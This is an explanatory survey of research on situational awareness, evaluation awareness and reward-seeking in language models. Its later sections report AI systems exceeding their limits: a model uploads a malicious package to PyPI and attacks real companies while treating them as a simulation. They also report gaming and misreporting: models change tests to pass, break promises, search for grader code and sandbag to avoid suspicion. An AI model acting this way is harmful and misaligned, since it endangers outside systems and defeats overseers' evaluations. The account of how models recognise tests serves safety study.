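This pattern resembles a fading memory. Suppose each new group reduces the trace of every earlier one to 60% of its strength. After six groups, the traces from oldest to newest are

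0.08, 0.13, 0.22, 0.36, 0.60, 1.00

so they are in order, and the gaps are widest between the most recent groups. The researchers observed wider gaps there too, and probes told recent neighbouring groups apart more easily than old ones. But fading can't be the whole story. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet a probe still told the first from the last with about 63% accuracy.

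This result fits poorly with the principle that models learn whatever lowers the loss. If documents come in random order, knowing when the model read one doesn't help it predict the next. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered whether favouring recently learned facts could help when documents on one topic arrive close together. But the line pointed in much the same direction in separate training runs, which suggests that it already existed by the end of pretraining, where such clustering is less likely. They think the signal may persist because nothing in training pushes the model to remove it.

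Models can represent training order, though a forecaster who considered only a variable's usefulness would have predicted that they don't. The training procedure can itself leave traces, so a forecast should also cover variables that affect how the parameters change. A representation of training order could matter for synthetic document finetuning, in which developers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. The researchers speculate that a model could recognise these beliefs as recent and treat them differently, but nobody has shown this.

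A model may also represent the order in which it learned things without knowing the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that change over time, such as who holds a title. No model's answers pointed to a single year.

### Acting on descriptions of itself

A model needs *situational awareness* to infer what process it is in. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define this as knowing in detail how developers build and test models like it, recognising which stage of that process it is in, and knowing that these facts apply to itself. In their example of the last part, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He might read that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he won't look for it until he realises that he is Brad Pitt.

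Predicting papers, code and news articles encourages a model to learn the general facts they contain about how models are trained. Pretraining does less to encourage the model to connect these facts to itself, because the task is to predict what people wrote. Later training can reward the model for accurate statements about itself, such as which company made it.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description that it has only read. They finetuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin mentioned earlier, but gave no examples of these seven responding to users. They then asked the models to answer questions as each chatbot would. GPT-3 failed after training on 300 copies of each description. After training on 300 different paraphrases, it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 2% before finetuning. When the prompt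 named only Pangolin's maker, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best model averaged 9%. Models recalled the descriptions much more easily than they acted on them.

A second stage showed how such knowledge could affect later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews, with the reward

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if it is in German

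The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus, and their reward levelled off at 0.94. Models that had read about it were answering in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and their reward reached 9.16. Documents about an AI system can therefore change which behaviours a model tries, and training can then reinforce those behaviours.

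These experiments were meant to forecast when situational awareness would appear, by measuring a simpler ability that improves gradually with model size. Larger models scored higher. But in a talk later that year, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) said that much of this was because larger models were better at the tasks even with the description in the prompt. After allowing for that, he saw little improvement with size, so the trend was a weak basis for a forecast.

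### Learning which sources to trust

Public text about AI is often outdated or wrong, so a model that learns about itself from documents also has to infer which ones are reliable. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news sources. Other documents agreed with one source 75% of the time and with the other 25%. For chatbots that these documents didn't cover, the model gave the more reliable source's description 92% of the time.

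*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that reliability can also change how much a model learns from new documents. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with codes, then finetuned a model on questions about those people and on definitions of the codes. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, such as a definition saying that a code stood for Cleopatra when the answers described a queen. The other tag marked definitions that didn't agree with the answers.

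In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new codes. It later answered questions about these codes better if the definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples. The effect was small but consistent. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers, so a false definition with the reliable tag could still teach it something false.

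One possible explanation involves *gradients*, which give the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. After a small training step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by about

−η · (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

If the gradients for a definition and a related question point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. The researchers found that after the first stage, gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the gradients for their related questions, even before the model had trained on these definitions. They don't know what causes the alignment.

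A more intuitive explanation is that the tags came to mean "true" and "false". But the researchers point out that this wouldn't have been enough to predict the result, since nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The explanation also fits poorly with one of their tests, in which they asked the model directly for the name behind a code. The model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one.

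### Scores for situational awareness

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) measures how much models know about themselves and their circumstances. It has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*. Some answers are in public text, but others depend on which model is being tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* gives two examples of the second kind, one in which a model has to count the tokens in a string of rare words and another in which it has to predict its own reply to a prompt.

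The most recent scores come from TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, which uses a smaller, multiple-choice version with five tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79%, Claude 3 Opus 67% and GPT-4o 59%. There are no scores for today's leading models.

Scores differ widely between the tasks that make up the total. Inspect Evals reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 86% on facts about language models when the prompt reminded it that it was one. It scored 47% when asked at which of four stages, from pretraining to deployment, it would most likely have encountered a text. When asked whether a text came from testing or real use, it scored 52%, and guessing would score 50%. So it knew how developers build language models but was much worse at working out where it was in that process.

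Newer models have probably improved at this too. If the five tasks count equally, a model that scores 85% overall must average at least 62.5% on the two tasks about stages, even if it gets everything else right. Claude 3 Opus averaged 49% on those two tasks.

It is less clear that the scores measure self-knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that they correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and that a model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it. Low scores can also mislead. *revising stages oversight* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did no better than chance at telling tests from real use, but that modified versions of the task suggested more awareness and gave partly contradictory results.

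## Whether the model is being tested, and by whom

Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better in the test than it will afterwards, or hide some of its abilities. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*. Claude 3 Opus hardly showed it on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Newer models clearly have it, and in 2025 researchers proposed a law for forecasting how it grows with model size.

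### The clues and why a model might learn them

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) uses a list of four kinds of clue that a prompt is a test. The prompt may have the format of an exam, such as multiple-choice options. It may contain artificial details, such as a mock website. The model may remember the benchmark the prompt comes from. Or the model may work out from the context that someone wants to measure a particular ability.

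*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also distinguishes clues in an unrealistic environment from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove the first kind, but a request that real users almost never make will look suspicious in any setting.

The loss principle predicts some of this. In pretraining text, an exam question usually comes before an answer in a standard form, while the text after a casual message is much less predictable, so recognising exams lowers the loss. But this mainly explains why a model would recognise the format. Inferring the purpose of a question lowers the loss only when the purpose changes the text that follows, and a multiple-choice question has the same kind of answer whether it comes from an examiner or from someone who wants help.

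Reinforcement learning may also train models to infer a task's purpose, since working out what a grader checks can raise the reward. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

Developers can test a new model by giving it the start of a real conversation and having it write the next reply. If the prompt is identical to a real one, the model can't tell from the prompt alone that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism* reports that models tested this way show about as much evaluation awareness as they do in real use.

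### How well models can tell

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

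Later papers give different figures for the human score. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The lower figure may be for chat transcripts only, which are the ones Nayan and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 12 more recent models and 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did best, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. Today's leading models are newer than these. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts and questions changed.

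The results also depend on which question is asked. Questions that Needham and colleagues had selected for one model underestimated other models by up to 0.08. When asked about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost always said it was to get a practical task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are reasonable, so a forecast has to specify which question it is about.

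A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Laboratories therefore also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deceived less partly because it recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

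These counts are hard to interpret. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use, but notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

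METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was easy to see. It said it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise advises readers to consider the evidence on evaluation awareness when they interpret a lack of failures.

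### A power law in model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues proposed their law in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). They used linear probes, which measure a model's internal representations rather than its answers to questions.

They began with about 200 short prompts, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the model knew it was under evaluation. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for real use from the average for testing, which gave a direction v. They then ran the model on 400 different prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and gave each one the score

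score = average over tokens of (h · v)

where h is the activation at a token. Finally, they calculated how well these scores separated tests from real use and took the best layer:

strength = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

The formula uses the absolute difference because a probe that ranks every prompt in reverse separates the two groups as well as one that ranks them correctly.

The strength rose with size across four families of open models, which ranged from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers described this as a power law,

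strength = a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters, and concluded that it would allow forecasts for larger models. However, they drew a smoothed trend line without giving values for a and b, so nobody can use the published law to calculate a prediction.

Such a law also can't hold indefinitely, because the strength can't exceed 0.5. If b were 0.2, for example, a tenfold increase in model size would multiply the strength by 1.58. A strength of 0.30 would become 0.48, and another tenfold increase would put it above 0.5.

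The evidence within model families was limited. The researchers list five sizes of Gemma 3 but no more than two of any other family, and the largest Gemma didn't fit its family's pattern. They also tested Qwen 2.5, whose scores did not rise with size, but left it out of the main analysis because they suspected it had been trained on benchmark data.

### More sizes and no law

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test.

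| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Position of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Accuracy when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
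| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

The scores for Qwen 2.5 rise, fall and partly recover, while those for Gemma 2 fall throughout. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is therefore probably real, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance.

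The highest score came from Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues probed 35 open models using the same set of prompts, and their highest score, 0.86, came from the same model at about the same depth. That result is hard to reconcile with a general law that strength grows with size.

Probe scores are also weak evidence of what a model can report. The small Llama did no better than chance when asked, although 40% of its answers were unusable. Across the models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the strength of the probe signal did not correlate significantly with how well models classified transcripts (−0.11). A law that correctly predicts probe scores might therefore not predict which models can recognise a test.

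### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers' data conflict less than their conclusions. Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 is the only family both tested, and neither found a steady rise in it. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, both found the strongest signal within the first few layers.

The main question is whether Chaudhary and colleagues were right to exclude Qwen. They relied on earlier evidence, mostly from other benchmarks. Manek tested the Situational Awareness Dataset itself by giving each model the first 60% of a question and comparing its continuation with the original. The continuations matched poorly for every model. Every model also predicted these questions less well than similar ones, whereas memorisation would have made them easier to predict.

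These checks don't rule out broader exposure to writing about AI tests. But even if the exclusion was justified, it makes the law much less useful, because a forecaster would need to know in advance whether a new model family will follow it.

Differences in scoring may also contribute. Chaudhary and colleagues counted reversed rankings as a strong signal, whereas Manek reports the highest AUROC. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.25 at one layer and 0.586 at another, where chance is 0.5. Chaudhary and colleagues would use the first layer, which is 0.25 from chance, while Manek would report the second, which is only 0.086 from chance. Manek describes his scores as independent of direction, so he may have corrected for this, but I can't tell from his paper.

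The measurements are also sensitive to technical choices. When Chaudhary and colleagues changed the template that marks the parts of a conversation, the score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, shifted substantially. Choosing the best layer for each model gives larger models an advantage, because they have more layers to choose from.

Size may also be the wrong variable. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify transcripts, and a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. If developers train different sizes or families differently, a curve based on size alone will mix the effects of size and training.

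### Format or purpose

A more basic problem is that these probes may not be measuring awareness of a test at all. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, unlike most messages from real users. If a probe's training examples always combine purpose and format in this way, they don't determine whether it should learn to detect the purpose or the format.

Devbunova separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding casual test questions and real users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often two probes labelled each kind of prompt as a test.

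| Examples used to train the probe | Benchmark questions | Casual test questions | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions and users' messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned format. The second seems to have learned purpose, but it could also have learned to recognise the few sources the prompts came from. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as a test, which is a serious failure for a probe meant to detect testing.

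This is only indirect evidence about the probes in the scaling papers, which came from different examples. But the models' own answers have the same weakness. When Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the best model reached only 0.622.

The clues that models use may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary asked six open models to explain their guesses. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial details more than 90% of the time. Those with 12 to 14 billion did so about 60% of the time, and more often cited memory or reasoning about purpose. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but in a second test, the larger of two Phi-3 models also relied less on a few key words.

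This could help explain the irregular scaling curves. If small models detect format and larger ones also detect purpose, a probe built from the same 200 prompts may measure different things at different model sizes. It would also fit Manek's finding that the best layer changes so much, although the early layers of the largest models seem an unlikely place for sophisticated reasoning about purpose.

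We can therefore forecast with some confidence that a model will represent whether a prompt looks like a benchmark. We can't reliably forecast when it will recognise a test that looks like real use. Recognising a test also doesn't determine how the model behaves. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess the response reduced their compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points, and telling them the situation was real reduced it by a similar 5.8 points.

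### Who is running the test

There is very little evidence that models infer who is testing them. In a LessWrong post, Ivanov says that in METR's tests of GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly identified METR or Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as the source of a test. This doesn't show how well the model recognised them, because that would require a count of both its right and wrong guesses.

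METR also planted false labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. The model was using information about the test's purpose, but METR had supplied that information.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. The model added optional notes about data types to its Python code in tests, but not in real use. This shows that a model can connect an evaluator's identity with a behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would teach a model to do so.

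Models can also be badly wrong about what a test is for. Forkast reports on a model that tried to game one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

There seem to be no published experiments on whether models can tell one laboratory's tests from another's, or infer what type of person rates their answers. They plausibly could, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a journalist from 150 words. Researchers could check by having several organisations write tests on the same subjects, then asking a model which organisation wrote each test on new subjects. The model would have to beat a simple classifier based on word counts to show that it was detecting more than vocabulary.

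### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

Models can also believe they are in a test when their actions have real effects. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

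By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and become more sceptical, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

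This gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the instruction about a simulation. Suppose that instruction justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent pieces would then raise the probability of the real internet to

2¹⁰ / (2¹⁰ + 99) ≈ 0.91

But if the simulation could imitate the internet perfectly, the same evidence would be equally likely whether the internet was real or simulated, so it shouldn't change the odds. Mythos 5 often reasoned like this, describing real websites as part of a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

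Other results are harder to defend as reasonable caution. Anthropic replayed the incident up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By its 250th action, that share had fallen to about 15%, although the model had kept encountering evidence that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

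Changing what the model said about its environment did not reliably change what it did. When it received stronger evidence that the system was real, just before it committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet did stop the original upload, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

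The model may have represented more doubt than it stated. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of them the descriptions were of something real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can contain fabrications.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

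Forecasters should separate whether a model will form a belief about being tested from whether that belief will be correct. AUROC can hide the difference because it measures only whether tests rank above real use. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, and the models called them tests about half the time. A model that habitually assumes it is in a test will be right whenever developers test it, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem.

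When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was simulated this time, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have recognised the real internet.

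## What the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model can gain more from knowing what the grader rewards than from knowing whether it is in a test. Two researchers forecast early on that models would learn this. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), imagined a very capable model trained with human feedback on many kinds of task. She argued that it would learn how its supervisors judged it and do whatever scored well, including misleading them where that scored better than honesty. Steinhardt similarly forecast in 2023 that models would learn their raters' blind spots, which follows from his principle that training tends to produce any ability that improves the score.

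Both forecasts depend on graders making mistakes. Suppose a grader agrees with the developers on 97% of tasks and rewards an answer they wouldn't want on the other 3%. A model that always does what the developers want misses the reward on that 3%, while a model that has worked out the grader's standard can earn it on every task. This advantage is small but lasts throughout training. It would disappear with a perfect grader, unless thinking about the grader also helped the model find good answers.

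Alex Turner gave the main contrary argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which need not involve any idea of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes an example that fits his argument. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, so reward and the coin both shaped its behavior without becoming its target.

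Forecasting which target an agent will pick up in such cases is a separate problem. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in over 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features are one influence on how the agents generalise.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Turner shows that a model can earn reward without thinking about it. Cotra and Steinhardt were writing about models that already know a great deal about how people train AI, and such a model could arrive at the idea of a grader much more easily than the agent with the coin could.

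### The same behaviour from different aims

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This can vary with the setting, so a model might think about graders in coding tasks but hardly at all in casual conversation. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

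When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers give the same answers. More training data of this kind can't distinguish them, just as more archaic bird names couldn't distinguish a nineteenth-century speaker from one who was old-fashioned only about birds.

When a model has learned the wrong target, developers usually try to fix it by adding examples where the right and wrong targets call for different behaviour. For the game-playing agent, they can move the coin. This doesn't work for reward-seeking, because whenever the grader correctly rewards the intended behaviour in a new example, a reward-seeker will produce that behaviour too and lose no reward.

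Asking the model or reading its reasoning only partly solves the problem. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and it can recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader's preferences conflicted with the user's, treated the task as a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

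### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

To get around this, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning to change what models believed about the grader, and observed the effect on their behaviour. The claims in the invented documents were false and sometimes absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A model would probably not have believed them if it had read them in a prompt.

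The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a feature of Python code that has two equally good options, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Describe a world in which the grader rewards one option and another authority, such as users, prefers the other.
3. Have a language model break the description into separate facts and expand them into about 4,600 documents for each authority, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
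4. Finetune one copy of the model on all these documents, about 20 million tokens.
5. Finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
6. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses the feature.

The documents describe only what the authorities reward or prefer. If they had also described AI models writing code in the rewarded style, a copy could have imitated those models without caring about the grader.

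The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies. If R is the share of answers that use double quotation marks, then

gap = R(grader rewards double, users prefer single) − R(grader rewards single, users prefer double)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers replaced each R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale a rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36, and a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.40.

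### Why the grader needs an opponent

The researchers first tried a simpler version, in which the documents covered one authority at a time. It failed on models with known loyalties, because the models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact style of code. The model's reasoning showed that it had concluded the leadership must support EU law and had adopted the style for the leadership's sake. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. It would make a test of the grader alone meaningless, because a model that cares only about users could reasonably assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

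Stating both preferences removes this ambiguity. If the model has learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops, it can't write comprehensions thinking that users want them.

To test whether the contrastive version could recover a model's target, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with its own target over every other authority. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points.

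The method also recovered the target on three other sets of tasks, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds of training. A forecaster should therefore trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. One set of documents may be more convincing than the other, but that can't explain why two versions of a model respond differently to the same documents.

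### Sensitivity to the grader during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers set four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) against each other in every pairing and used three features of coding style, which took 36 finetuned copies of each version.

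The researchers tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the task sets from the earlier check, and the other ten put the model in a difficult position, such as having to decide whether to falsify a compliance report. They scored only the style of the code in these ten, because they thought ambiguous situations make models think more about what is being graded.

Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps among those three stayed small. The grader's lead clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but the evidence was mixed on moral dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

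Later versions may instead have learned the documents better. The pairs without the grader are some evidence against this, but they are not decisive, because a model that gives users and EU law equal weight will show no gap between them however well it has learned the documents. The researchers also examined several other possibilities, including longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to recall what it has learned. They concluded that none of these adequately explained the change.

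Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The researchers expected beliefs about the grader to affect the late version more than the early one, as they had with coding style. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early version | Late version |
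| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. It may have assumed this already. The large change came from learning the opposite, which made the model much more honest even though it had also learned that the leadership didn't want honesty.

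The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to promises. This is a reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

These results are the best evidence so far for the forecasts by Cotra and Steinhardt, but they cover only part of what the two predicted. The researchers supplied the beliefs about what the grader rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a model uses such beliefs once it has them, and that o3 used them more as training went on, but not that o3 would have formed them without help.

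### Models that had learned to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should find more in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass coding tests by changing the tests. The table shows, in percentage points, the average gap in the grader's favour for the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks.

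| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents didn't mention how these models cheated, so the larger gaps suggest that training had taught them something broader than a single trick. The ranking also matched Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss model had learned to seek reward faster and mentioned it more openly. The smaller figures for Kimi are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

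The rise during training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found no rise. This was a project for a training course, and the method is hard to set up. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that on a new model nobody could tell an absence of reward-seeking from a poor setup. Even in their own experiments, the copies sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task. But their evidence for a rise comes from one training run of one model, so the forecast that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking has clearly succeeded once and apparently failed once.

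### Finding the grader without help

The evidence that models infer things about graders on their own is mainly their written reasoning. In one transcript from the o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model noticed the conflict and gave an even number. On evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at one in 39% to 42%. These rates hardly changed between the two versions, but sensitivity to beliefs about the grader rose sharply. Perhaps the early version already thought about graders but gave their judgement less weight.

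Schoen, one of the paper's authors, has written that models in agentic coding tasks reason about a literal "grader" and search for one. This grader doesn't seem to be a person. The models also speculate about how a given type of task is likely to be scored. A forecaster who had expected models to picture a human supervisor, as Cotra's scenario suggests, would have been right about the variable but wrong about its form.

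Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other companies' models. According to Anthropic, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model had inferred what would earn a high score and what might make an overseer suspicious.

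Some of these inferences never appear in the model's reasoning. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training environments where cheating is easy from those where it is hard, and the distinction became sharper during training. When Anthropic pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Claude Fable 5 therefore represented the variable and used it, even though nobody had planted a belief about it.

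Models also try to find out how they will be scored. Højmark and colleagues report that both the early and late versions of o3 searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Looking for the grader suggests that a model treats the grader's standard as worth finding out, though it isn't the same as inferring that standard from training.

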